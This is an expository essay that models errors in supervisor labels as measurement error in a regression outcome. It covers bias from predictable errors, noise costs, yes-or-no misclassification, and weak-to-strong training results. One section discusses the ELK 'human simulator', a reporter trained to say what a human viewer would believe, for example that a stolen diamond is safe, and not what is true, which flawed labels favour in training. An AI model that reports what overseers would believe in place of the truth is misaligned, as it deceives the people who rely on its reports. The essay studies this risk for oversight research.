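# Classical and non-classical measurement error in outcomes as a model of supervisor errors

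## Labels as measurements of the truth

Measurement error is the difference between a quantity's recorded value and its true value. It is one of the oldest problems in statistics, and *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) traces it to the 1870s. A well-known result in econometrics, the branch of statistics used in economics, concerns error in the variable that an analysis tries to predict. With enough data, this error does not distort the answer if it is unrelated to the variables used for prediction, but it does if it is related to them.

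Machine learning has the same problem. Developers train models on labels, which are answers that people or other models have attached to examples, and some of these labels are wrong. If we treat each label as an imperfect measurement of the truth, the econometric result also applies to the trained model. This matters most where nobody can supply correct labels in bulk, such as when people have to judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves.

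### Regression in one example

Regression estimates the average of one variable, called the outcome or dependent variable, at given values of others, called the regressors. The usual method is least squares, which the textbook chapter *Conditional Expectation and Projection* introduces as a tool for estimating this conditional average.

Suppose a software firm wants to know how the number of bugs in a program varies with its length. Bugs are the outcome and length is the regressor. Across all the firm's programs, the average is one bug plus two more for every hundred lines of code, so programs of 400 lines have nine bugs on average. The coefficient on length is two bugs per hundred lines. The firm does not know this coefficient, so it takes fifty programs whose bugs it has counted and fits the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the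 counts. The slope of that line is the firm's estimate of the coefficient.

Another sample of fifty programs would give a different slope, perhaps 1.8 or 2.3. Bias is the average of such estimates over many samples minus the true coefficient. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true coefficient as the sample grows. More data reduces variance, but it doesn't reduce a bias that comes from faulty records, because the new records have the same fault.

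### What a student estimates

The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them. The student inputs are everything the student can condition on when it predicts a label. Training adjusts the student to reduce a loss, which is a numerical penalty for the distance between prediction and label.

Take all the training cases that share the same inputs x. Their labels L may differ, since the supervisor may have reacted to something that x leaves out, but the student has to give all of them the same prediction p. With squared loss the average penalty over these cases is

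E((L − p)² | x) = Var(L | x) + (E(L | x) − p)²

where E(L | x) is the average label at those inputs and Var(L | x) is the spread of the labels around it. The student has no influence on the spread. The other term disappears when p equals the average label, so that is where training pushes the prediction. The probability text *Least Squares Predictor* states the general form: no function of the inputs has a smaller mean squared error than the conditional average.

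Log loss, the usual choice for yes-or-no labels, also trains the student to predict the average label. If the supervisor answers yes in a share q of the cases with inputs x, a student that gives yes the probability p has an average loss of −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. This q is the average label when yes is written as 1 and no as 0. If the supervisor says yes to 70% of such cases, training moves the student's prediction towards 0.7, even if yes is the right answer in 90% of them.

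Neither calculation includes the truth. Both assume a student with plenty of data, enough flexibility to represent the average label, and training that runs to the minimum. Real students fall short of this to varying degrees, but a bigger student doesn't solve the problem, because flexibility only brings it closer to the average label. In *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) make the related complaint that their field has focused on the uncertainty of models and largely ignored the quality of the data, even though a model can guide decisions about the world only if its dataset represents the world well enough.

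### Truth plus error

Hausman writes the recorded outcome as the true outcome plus an error. Doing the same for a label gives L = Y + e, where Y is the true outcome and e is the supervisor error, the label minus the truth. Averaging both sides at given student inputs X gives

E(L | X) = E(Y | X) + E(e | X)

The left side is what the student learns. The first term on the right is the best prediction of the truth from the inputs. The remaining term is the part of the supervisor's error that is predictable from the inputs, and a student that fits its labels perfectly learns all of it.

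In the software firm example, a human reviewer now counts the bugs. If the reviewer overcounts by one as often as they undercount by one, whatever the program, the average count at each length is still one plus two per hundred lines, and a student trained on the counts learns the correct coefficient of 2. If the reviewer instead tires and misses an extra half a bug for every hundred lines, the average count is one plus 1.5 per hundred lines. The student then learns a coefficient of 1.5, and training on a million more reviewed programs would bring its estimate closer to 1.5 rather than 2.

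The parts of the two problems match as follows.

| Regression with a mismeasured outcome | Training on a supervisor's labels | The software firm |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Correct answer | Bugs in the program |
| Recorded outcome | Label | Reviewer's count |
| Regressors | Student inputs | Length |
| Measurement error | Supervisor error | Count minus bugs |
| Fitted regression | Trained student | Line through the reviewer's counts |

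Researchers who study risk scores already treat labels as measurements of the truth. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) describes a model that should predict who has diabetes but is trained on survey answers about who has been diagnosed. Diabetics with access to healthcare are more likely to be diagnosed. The labels therefore miss a larger share of diabetes cases among uninsured people, and a model that has insurance status as an input will understate their risk.

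Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, define label bias as measurement error in the dependent variable. They suspect it has received less attention than error in the regressors because people often assume that faulty labels differ from true ones by random noise. That assumption looks weak in medicine. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, point out that health data measure both outcomes and inputs imperfectly, and that algorithms trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors.

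### Weak-to-strong training

In those cases the faulty instrument is a clinic or a police force. It can also be another model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, wanted an experiment that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than they are, and used a small language model in place of the people. The procedure has three steps:

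1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its accuracy on test cases is the weak performance. Let it label a fresh set of examples.
2. Train a larger model on the supervisor's labels. Its accuracy, measured against the correct answers, is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train the same larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the larger model could do on the task.

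The score that Burns and colleagues report is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong performance − weak performance) / (strong ceiling − weak performance)

If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that is less accurate than its supervisor has a negative score.

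Burns and colleagues found positive values almost everywhere, from roughly 0.1 on one task to above 0.5 on others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results on the same measure. Two people spent a week tuning earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached 0.23, and a team of AI agents then reached 0.97. One of the agents' methods brought no significant gain on a production model. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, puts most of the baseline methods at around 0.2.

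PGR measures how much of the gap a student closes, but not which of the supervisor's errors the student dropped. A student with a PGR of 0.5 may have dropped the supervisor's random errors and kept every systematic one, or it may have dropped some of each. These are very different situations for anyone who plans to rely on the student.

The supervisor's accuracy does not determine the student's accuracy either. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write each weak supervisor as the target plus an error, as above, without assuming that the errors average to zero or are independent of anything. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error.

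### The truth or the supervisor

A student trained this way can learn to model either the truth or the supervisor. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. The equation for the average label shows why. In their experiments, the student gets the same examples that the supervisor labelled, so the label is a function of the student's inputs. The average label at those inputs is therefore the label itself, and every supervisor mistake is in principle predictable.

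Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the second possibility in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an earlier and more theoretical report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and can predict what the vault's camera will show. The AI's internal state may contain the fact that a thief has tampered with the camera. To extract such facts, the designers train an additional component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using answers from people who have watched the video as labels. The reporter could become a direct translator, which puts the information in the AI's internal state into human terms and so gives the answer a person *should* believe. It could also become a human simulator, which predicts what a person *would* believe after watching the video and reports that. If a thief has taken the diamond and the tampering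 fools the viewer, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues observe that if human labelers ever make a mistake, training favors the simulator, because the simulator copies the mistake and the translator does not. Under squared loss, a student that predicts the average truth E(Y | X) has a higher loss than one that predicts the average label. The difference is the average of E(e | X)², the square of the predictable part of the error. For the tired reviewer and 400-line programs, the average error is two bugs, so the extra loss is four. If the average error is zero at every value of the inputs, the two students make identical predictions and there is no extra loss.

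The measurement-error view addresses how mistakes in the labels influence training, which is only part of the worry in the 2021 report. Christiano and colleagues spend little time on these mistakes, partly because they see several promising ways to reduce or tolerate them, and partly because training could produce a simulator even with perfect labels. The two reporters would then agree on every training case and differ only on later cases that are too hard for people to judge, so an average over training cases cannot tell them apart.

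That pull depends on the student's inputs as well as on the supervisor. Suppose the reviewer instead counts two bugs too few whenever the comments in the code sound confident, that half the programs of every length have such comments, and that tone is unrelated to the real number of bugs. A student that receives both length and tone will learn to subtract two bugs for confident comments, as the reviewer does. If the student receives only length, it trains on the same labels, but their error averages minus one at every length. It therefore learns the right coefficient on length, and its predictions are all one bug too low but still rank programs correctly by expected bugs.

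Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same effect in simulated crime data, where arrests serve as the label for criminal behaviour and the police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others. Leaving neighbourhood out of the model made it worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting behaviour when neighbourhood had little to do with behaviour.

Withholding an input can also remove useful evidence about the truth. Length, for example, affects the tired reviewer's mistakes, but it is also the firm's main evidence about bugs. Simply giving the student less information doesn't solve the problem either. When the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for training an honest reporter, several entrants suggested restricting how much of the AI's internal state the reporter can use, so that it could not work out what a person would believe. *ELK prize results* replies that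 determining what the person will believe sometimes takes less information than determining what is true, in which case the restriction favours the simulator. The choice of inputs therefore has to depend on what each reveals about the truth and about the supervisor's mistakes, with the aim of making those mistakes look like noise to the student.

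## What error in the outcome does to a regression

A supervisor's mistakes act as noise in the student's training if the student's inputs do not help to predict them. When the student is a linear regression, a few lines of algebra make this precise and give the size of the bias when the inputs do predict the mistakes.

### The bias is the error slope

With one input X, the least-squares slope is the covariance of X with the outcome, divided by the variance of X. Covariance is positive if two variables tend to be above their averages together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they have no linear relation. Since each label L is Y + e, the slope from a regression on labels splits into two parts:

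Cov(X, L) / Var(X) = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) + Cov(X, e) / Var(X)

A regression with correct labels would give a slope of Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). The remainder, Cov(X, e) / Var(X), is the error slope, which is the slope from a regression of the supervisor error on the input. For the tired reviewer, the error slope is −0.5, so the regression gives a coefficient of 1.5 instead of the true 2.

The same split works with several inputs. If X is now a table with a row for each case and a column for each input, the least-squares coefficients are

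b = (X′X)⁻¹X′L = (X′X)⁻¹X′Y + (X′X)⁻¹X′e

and the last term contains the coefficients from regressing the error on all the inputs together. Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, derive a more general version that also allows for errors in the regressors. The split is exact in every sample, because least squares multiplies the outcomes by weights that depend only on the inputs and then adds them up. As the sample grows, the part from the true outcomes settles at the true coefficients and the part from the errors settles at the error slope.

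Errors that average zero overall can still have an error slope. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a researcher uses a language model in place of survey participants. The researcher regresses an outcome, such as donation size, on political affiliation, with half the sample in each of two groups. The model's answers are too high by δ/2 on average for one group and too low by δ/2 for the other. These errors cancel across the sample, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by δ. If the true difference is $10, and the model's answers are $2 too high for the group that donates more and $2 too low for the other, the regression gives $14.

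Conversely, if the answers are $2 too high for everybody, the overall average is $2 too high but the estimated difference is still $10, because a constant has zero covariance with every variable. This constant error only moves the intercept, which is the prediction when all inputs are zero. A student with this fault can still pick the best of several answers, but comparing its predictions with a fixed threshold would be a mistake.

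Error slopes can be large in practice. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme in which trained people had scored essays by first- and second-grade pupils. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44, while scores from eight language models for the same essays gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. If we take the human scores as the truth, the error slope on the programme was between roughly −0.25 and −0.09, so all eight models underrated the essays of pupils in the programme relative to those of other pupils. A model's correlation with the human scores was a poor guide to its bias. The model with the highest correlation, 0.73, gave a modest estimate of the effect, and the model that came closest to the human estimate had a correlation of only 0.65.

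Self-reports can have the same fault. *Measurement Error in Earnings Data in the Health and Retirement Study* compares survey answers with tax records and finds that the error rises with education, so the survey answers overstate the earnings advantage of a college degree by about 7%.

### What unpredictable error costs

If the error slope is zero, the error still makes the estimates less precise. In the regression on labels, each case departs from the true line by its own natural deviation plus the supervisor error. When the two are unrelated, their variances add. Nab, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials*, write the total as σ² + τ², where σ² is the variance of the true outcome around the line and τ² is the variance of the error. With one input and n cases, the standard error of the slope, which measures how much the estimate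 would vary from sample to sample, is approximately

√((σ² + τ²) / (n · Var(X)))

According to Hausman, the error makes the coefficient less precise and lowers both its t-statistic (the coefficient divided by its standard error) and the R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the regression accounts for). More data makes up for the loss of precision but not for the lower R².

Nab and colleagues ran simulations based on a trial of iron supplements in pregnancy, with a true effect on haemoglobin of 6.9 grams per litre. Random measurement error left the average estimate at about 6.9 but raised the variance of the estimates by about 55%. The share of simulated trials that failed to detect the effect rose from about 20% to 38%.

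Because this cost can be paid in data, cheap and noisy labels are sometimes the better purchase. *Silence is golden, but my measures still see* argues this for large, simple clinical trials, where a cheaper outcome measure can be more cost-effective than the gold standard. The formula for the standard error also shows how to spend a fixed labelling budget. Suppose a developer can afford n labels and gives k of them to each of n/k cases, then averages them. Averaging cuts the error variance to τ²/k, but there are fewer cases, so the variance of the slope is proportional to

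(σ² + τ²/k) / (n/k) = (kσ² + τ²) / n

This is smallest at k = 1. If unlabelled cases cost nothing and the errors are unpredictable, labelling new cases is better than relabelling the same ones. Relabelling by the same supervisor does not help with predictable errors either, since the average of several labels with the same bias still has that bias.

### Error in a regressor

Error in an input behaves differently. Suppose the firm records each program's length with a random error, so that the recorded length is the true length z plus η. If η is unrelated to everything else, the slope converges to

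β · Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(η))

where β is the true slope. With an error variance a quarter as large as the variance of true length, a slope of 2 shrinks to 1.6. The errors spread the points out horizontally without moving them vertically, which flattens the line, and *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes the same flattening in machine-learning models. More data doesn't help. Hausman calls the tendency of estimates to come out too small the "Iron Law of Econometrics", and cites a review in which it cuts estimates of the return to schooling by 25% to 33%. For a student the shrinkage is often harmless. If the student will see lengths with the same kind of error after training, then 1.6 is the right slope for predicting bugs from the recorded length, and 2 would make its predictions too extreme. The errors that concern us here are therefore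 those in the labels.

### From a line to a flexible student

With enough data and squared loss, a neural network learns the average truth plus the average error at each input value x. This average error, which Hullman and colleagues call the bias function b(x), takes the place of the error slope. Errors can change only a few coefficients in a linear student, but a flexible student such as a neural network can reproduce b(x) whatever its shape.

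*Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the harmless case by training networks to remove noise from photographs. Such networks are usually trained with a noisy image as input and a clean version as the target. *Noise2Noise* replaced the clean target with a second noisy version of the same photograph, with fresh noise of mean zero. On three test sets, the networks scored an average of 31.63 decibels with clean targets and 31.61 with noisy ones, where higher means closer to the clean image. The training loss stayed high throughout because no network can predict fresh noise, but the networks still learned to recover the clean image.

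They also tried different ways of dividing a fixed budget of exposures among scenes, treating the average of 19 noisy shots as a clean image. Two noisy shots of each of 1,000 scenes gave better results than 20 shots of each of 100 scenes, which is consistent with the formula for the labelling budget.

*Self-supervised Dynamic CT Perfusion Image Denoising with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that if the noise in the target has an average g(x) that depends on the clean image x, the network converges to x + g(x), the truth plus the predictable error. If the noise in the target is instead correlated with the noise in the input, the network can use the input noise to predict the target noise, so some noise remains in its output.

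### How unrelated the error has to be

"Unrelated" can mean several things, and a linear student requires a weaker condition than a flexible student does. Each condition in the table implies the ones above it.

| Condition | Meaning | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero covariance | The error has no linear relation to any input | The slopes of a linear student |
| Mean independence | The average error is the same at every value of the inputs | The predictions of a flexible student, up to a constant |
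| Full independence | The whole distribution of errors is the same whatever the inputs and the true outcome | The usual formula for standard errors as well |

An error can have zero covariance with an input without being mean independent of it. For example, a supervisor might overrate very short and very long answers and underrate those of medium length. If the error and the distribution of length are both symmetric around the average length, the overrating at the two ends cancels and the covariance of length and error is zero. A linear student then learns the right slope on length, but a flexible student learns the U-shaped error, as does a linear student given squared length as an additional input.

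The linear student's protection also depends on the mix of training cases. If the developer drops the short answers from the dataset, only the rising half of the U remains, and the error slope becomes positive even though the supervisor has not changed. Mean independence does not depend on the mix, because it holds at each value of the inputs separately. A developer who trains a neural network should therefore aim for mean independence, and finding no correlation between the errors and any single input does not establish it.

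Full independence fails if, for example, the supervisor's judgements are more erratic on long answers but still right on average. Nab and colleagues show that this kind of error does not bias the estimated effect but invalidates the usual formula for its standard error. Each label on a long answer also gives a student less information, so the student needs more of these labels.

The textbook assumption is stricter than a student needs in another way. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, define classical error as uncorrelated with the true value of the mismeasured variable, the other variables, and the errors in measuring those variables. An error that varies with the true outcome usually causes bias, because inputs that predict the outcome also predict the error. But if the error varies only with the part of the outcome that the inputs cannot predict,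 the student's slopes are still correct.

### An example with accuracy and length

Suppose a developer wants a student to predict the quality of answers. The true quality of an answer is its accuracy plus noise with a variance of 1, which stands for everything else that makes an answer good or bad. The student sees accuracy and length, which are uncorrelated. The developer measures each in standard deviations from its average, so both have a variance of 1. Length has no effect on quality, so the correct slopes on accuracy and length are (1, 0).

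An erratic supervisor adds pure noise with a variance of 1 to an answer's true quality. A length-biased supervisor instead adds half the answer's standardized length, so an answer two standard deviations longer than average gets one point too many. The table shows what a linear student learns from each supervisor with plenty of data, and how precise its slopes are with 100 labelled answers.

| Labels | Slopes on accuracy and length | Variance around the line | R² | Standard error with 100 answers |
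|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Erratic supervisor | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Length-biased supervisor | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The erratic supervisor's labels double the variance around the line, so the student needs 200 answers to match the precision of 100 correct labels. A common rule for planning trials, which Nab and colleagues cite, divides the original sample size by the reliability of the measure, often defined as the share of its variance that comes from true differences. Here the reliability is 2/3, so the rule gives 150 answers. That is too few because accuracy already explains half of the variance in true quality, and the noise has to be compared with the half that remains.

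For the length-biased supervisor, the 95% confidence interval for the slope on length is about 0.30 to 0.70 with 100 answers and about 0.48 to 0.52 with 10,000. The correct slope is 0, so the extra data only narrows the interval around a wrong value. The student scores two extra units of length the same as one extra unit of accuracy, so it ranks a long answer above a more accurate short one whenever the difference in length is more than twice the difference in accuracy.

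A developer who chose between the two supervisors by the usual measures of quality would choose the length-biased one, which trains the worse student. Its labels have the higher R², because the student can predict both the bias and the truth. They are also closer to the truth, with an average squared error of 0.25, against 1 for the erratic supervisor, and a correlation with true quality of 0.94, against 0.82.

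Yang and Wang found a similar reversal in a simulated drug-safety study with yes-or-no labels, where the true coefficient on treatment was 1.0. An annotator that was right 85% of the time and made its mistakes at random gave an estimate of 0.62, because even random mistakes in such labels cause bias. Two annotators that were right about 94% of the time, but missed more adverse events in one group of patients than in the other, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43. Both estimates were further from the true value than the less accurate annotator's.

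The developer also cannot find the bias by studying the labels more closely. An unbiased supervisor would produce slopes of (1, 0.5) if length improved answers by that amount, and the length-biased supervisor produces the same slopes when it does not. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs information from outside the labels, such as a set of answers whose true quality is known.

### The guarantee covers averages only

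Everything so far concerns the average outcome at given inputs. Some users want a student to estimate something else, such as how bad an answer could plausibly be. Quantile regression does this by estimating a chosen percentile of the outcome at given inputs. Error in the outcome biases these estimates even when it is fully independent of the inputs and the true outcome.

Suppose short and long answers have the same median quality, but the standard deviation of quality is 1 for short answers and 2 for long ones. If quality follows a normal distribution, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so it is 1.28 points higher for long answers than for short ones. Now let the supervisor add independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every label. The standard deviations of the labels are √5 ≈ 2.24 for short answers and √8 ≈ 2.83 for long ones, and the gap at the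 90th percentile falls to 0.76. The gap shrinks because the same noise raises the standard deviation more for short answers, which varied less to begin with. The medians remain equal, as do the averages.

*Errors in the Dependent Variable of Quantile Regression Models* (Hausman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) calls this compression bias. In one of its simulations, with 100,000 observations, a true coefficient rises from 1.11 at the 10th percentile to 2.46 at the 90th. With normally distributed outcome error of variance 16, the average estimates were about 1.37 and 2.11, so almost half of the difference disappeared. The estimate at the median was off by only 0.04. In real data, after correcting for likely errors in self-reported wages, Hausman and colleagues find that the return to education in 2000 was more than three times as large at the top of the wage distribution as anywhere else, while the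 standard method shows only a twofold difference.

The choice of loss has the same effect in machine learning. A student trained with squared loss learns the average of the labels, and one trained with absolute loss learns the median. When Lehtinen and colleagues covered their training images with random text, squared loss pulled the restored images towards the average colour of the text. Absolute loss recovered the original images, because most pixels at any point were free of text and the median was therefore the original colour.

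Transforming the labels before training can also break the guarantee. If a program has nine bugs and the reviewer counts eight half the time and ten the other half, the counts are right on average. But if the firm first converts the counts into a verdict, failing every program with ten bugs or more, half of these programs fail although none should. Logarithms and other curved transformations cause a milder version of this problem. In *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training*, Tinits and Mann (2025) found some combinations of curved transformation and loss that add very little bias. They needed the transformation to stop a few extremely bright pixels from dominating the training of an image denoiser. Their networks, trained only on noisy images, came close to the results of an earlier version trained on clean ones.

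## The kinds of error a supervisor can make

A developer can rarely compute the error slope directly, because that requires correct answers, but often knows something about how a supervisor goes wrong. For example, a grader may avoid extreme marks, or a reviewer may lack part of the evidence. Some of these errors harm the student much less than others.

One way to classify a supervisor is to compare cases with the same true outcome. Take all the answers whose true quality is 7 out of 10. If the supervisor gives the long ones and the short ones the same average mark, and the same goes for every other student input, the error is non-differential. It may depend on the true outcome but, given that outcome, it does not depend on the student inputs:

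E(L | Y, X) = E(L | Y)

If the long answers of quality 7 get higher marks than the short ones, the error is differential.

Non-differential error can still bias a student, but it usually distorts the size of the student's predictions without changing their order. Differential error can also change the order.

### Mean-reverting error

Suppose a grader marks answers from 0 to 10 and avoids both ends of the scale. An answer worth 9 gets 7.4 on average, and an answer worth 2 gets 3.2. The error is then 2 − 0.4Y plus noise, or in general

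e = c + dY + noise

with d negative. This is mean-reverting error, and people make it when they report their earnings in surveys. If the noise is unrelated to the inputs, the average label at given inputs is

E(L | X) = c + (1 + d) · E(Y | X)

Every coefficient of a linear student is therefore 1 + d times its true value, or 0.6 times for this grader. A flexible student learns a compressed version of the right function, whatever its shape. Its relative weights are correct, and it ranks answers correctly by expected quality.

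As with a constant error, this error causes problems when someone compares the predictions with a fixed threshold. A developer who accepts only answers with a predicted quality above 8 will reject everything, since even a perfect answer has a predicted quality of 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. More labels with the same error don't fix this, but a few correct labels could, because the developer only has to find c and d.

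Noise also does more harm when the error is mean-reverting, because the grader shrinks the real differences between answers and the same amount of noise then hides more of them. The erratic supervisor's noise has a variance of 1, the same as that of true quality around the regression line, so it doubled the number of labels the student needed. If that supervisor also shrank differences as this grader does, the student would need (0.6² + 1) / 0.6², or about 3.8, times as many labels as with correct ones to estimate a coefficient equally well relative to its size.

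We can't tell from the coefficient on a single input whether an error is mean-reverting. The software firm's tired reviewer lowers the coefficient on length from 2 to 1.5. A reviewer who finds three out of four bugs in every program also lowers it to 1.5, because d is then −0.25. To tell the two reviewers apart, we need another input. Suppose each late change to a program adds one bug on average, and late changes are unrelated to length.

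| Reviewer | Bugs per hundred lines | Bugs per late change | Lines equivalent to one late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Finds three out of four bugs | 1.5 | 0.75 | 50 |
| Tires with length | 1.5 | 1 | 67 |

A program of 800 lines with no late changes is expected to have one more bug than a program of 400 lines with seven late changes. A student who learns from the reviewer who finds three out of four bugs ranks the two programs correctly, but a student who learns from the tired reviewer ranks them in the wrong order.

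Under non-differential error, the average label need not be a linear function of the true outcome. A grader might separate bad answers sharply from mediocre ones but give good and excellent answers nearly the same mark. Breunig and Martin (2021), in *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable*, show that if the average label never falls as the true outcome rises, then under their assumptions the average label at given inputs is an increasing function of the average true outcome at those inputs. The labels then give the right sign for each effect and the right ratio between any two effects, but they may understate the size of an effect in one part of the range and overstate it in another.

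One of their assumptions is that the part of the outcome the inputs can't predict has the same distribution at all input values. Without it, even non-differential error can reverse a ranking. Suppose a reviewer stops counting at ten bugs. Programs from one team always have eight bugs, while those from another have five or twelve with equal probability, or 8.5 on average. The reviewer's counts average 8 for the first team and 7.5 for the second, so a student that has the team as an input and learns from these counts ranks the teams in the wrong order. The reviewer applies the same limit to both teams, but only the second team's programs ever exceed it. Mean-reverting error that is linear in the true outcome doesn't have this problem, because it shrinks every difference by the same factor.

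### Yes-or-no labels

If yes-or-no labels are coded as 1 and 0, the error (the label minus the truth) is 0 or −1 when the truth is 1, and 0 or +1 when the truth is 0. The average error is therefore lower when the truth is 1 than when it is 0, so the error cannot be classical unless every label is correct. *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models*, a 2013 working paper from the US Census Bureau, points out that such error causes bias in both linear and non-linear models.

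Let a0 be the probability that the supervisor says yes when the right answer is no, and a1 the probability that it says no when the right answer is yes. A yes label can come about in two ways, so its probability at inputs x is

(1 − a1) · P(Y = 1 | x) + a0 · (1 − P(Y = 1 | x))

Collecting terms gives the formula that Hausman uses for mismeasured yes-or-no outcomes:

P(L = 1 | x) = a0 + (1 − a0 − a1) · P(Y = 1 | x)

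This is mean-reverting error with c = a0 and d = −(a0 + a1), provided the two error rates do not depend on the inputs. If a0 is 0.1 and a1 is 0.2, the student's predictions run from 0.1 to 0.8 instead of from 0 to 1, and every difference in probability is 30% too small. A prediction of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. A student that answers yes only when its prediction exceeds 0.5 will wrongly answer no when the true probability is between 0.50 and 0.57.

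The mistake can be much larger for rare events. If 1% of a system's outputs are harmful, this supervisor marks 10.7% of them as harmful, and the student's predictions will average 10.7% too. The predictions still rank the outputs correctly as long as a0 + a1 is below 1. If the sum is 1, the labels contain no information about the truth, and if it is above 1, the student learns to rank the outputs in reverse.

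Small error rates can matter even though, by the formula, rates of 1% each shrink differences in probability by only 2%, because many models cannot represent the formula. Logit and probit, the standard regressions for yes-or-no outcomes, assume that the probability of a yes approaches 0 at one extreme of the inputs and 1 at the other. Suppose the true probability is one in ten thousand for some cases. A false-positive rate of 2% raises the share of yes labels among them to about one in fifty, two hundred times what it should be. Log loss heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to something that happens this often. The model can only raise the probability at this extreme by flattening its whole curve, which shrinks its coefficients.

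Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, found in simulations that as little as 2% misclassification could cause significant bias, even in large samples. A flexible student avoids this additional bias, because it can learn that the share of yes labels never falls below 2%, but its probabilities are still compressed.

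The machine-learning literature has its own names for these cases, which Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) list in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*.

| Name in machine learning | Error rates | Effect on a flexible student |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The same for a true yes and a true no | Compressed probabilities, but a cutoff of 0.5 still works |
| Class-conditional | Different for a true yes and a true no | Compressed probabilities and a misplaced cutoff, but the right order |
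| Instance-dependent | Different for different inputs | Possibly the wrong order |

Uniform and class-conditional errors are non-differential, and instance-dependent errors are differential. If the errors are class-conditional, and some cases are certain to be a no and others certain to be a yes, we can work out the error rates from the labels alone. The lowest share of yes labels at any inputs is a0, the rate at which a true no is labelled yes. The highest is 1 − a1, where a1 is the rate at which a true yes is labelled no. Guerdan and colleagues use this to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. The method fails if even the clearest cases are uncertain, because it then counts real uncertainty as supervisor error.

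### Best guesses

Some supervisors report their evidence faithfully but do not have all of it, unlike those discussed so far, who distort what they see. Hyslop and Imbens (2001), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, study records that are optimal predictions of the truth from some set of information. In their working paper from the previous year, they suggest that such records may arise when survey respondents who know they are unsure interpret a question about a value as a request for their best estimate.

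Let Z be the supervisor's evidence. A best-guess label is L = E(Y | Z), the average truth among all cases with that evidence. Its error is unrelated to the label, because a supervisor whose high guesses were usually too high could improve them by lowering them. The error must then be related to the truth. Since Y = L − e,

Cov(e, Y) = Cov(e, L) − Var(e) = −Var(e)

When the true outcome is unusually high, part of the reason is usually missing from the supervisor's evidence, so the guess tends to be too low. Best-guess labels also vary less than the true outcomes, whereas labels with classical error vary more.

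Whether this error harms a student depends on what the student sees. Suppose that all the student inputs are part of the supervisor's evidence. The law of iterated expectations states that averaging in two steps gives the same result as averaging in one, so

E(L | X) = E(E(Y | Z) | X) = E(Y | X)

and the student learns exactly what it would have learned from correct labels. For example, a reviewer might guess the number of bugs from a program's length and its test results, while the student sees only length. Some guesses for 400-line programs are too high and others too low, but the guesses average out to the true number of bugs in 400-line programs.

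A student may have an input that the supervisor lacked. Let Y = X1 + X2, where X1 and X2 are independent with mean zero and variance 1, and suppose the supervisor sees only X1. The supervisor's best guess of Y, which becomes the label, is L = X1. A student that sees both inputs could predict Y perfectly, but the labels don't depend on X2, so it learns slopes of (1, 0) instead of (1, 1) and predicts no better than a student that sees only X1.

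If the supervisor has partial evidence about X2, the student learns part of its effect. Suppose the supervisor also has a rough indicator that predicts 60% of the variance of X2. The student then learns slopes of (1, 0.6). Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, derives this shrinkage in general and notes that it has the same algebra as the bias from random error in a regressor.

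A supervisor can also attribute one input's effect to another input that is correlated with it. If X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.5, a supervisor who sees only X1 will guess 1.5 · X1, because X1 contains information about X2. A student that sees both inputs learns slopes of (1.5, 0), which overstates the effect of X1 and omits that of X2. A student that sees only X1 also learns a slope of 1.5, which is correct when X2 is not available.

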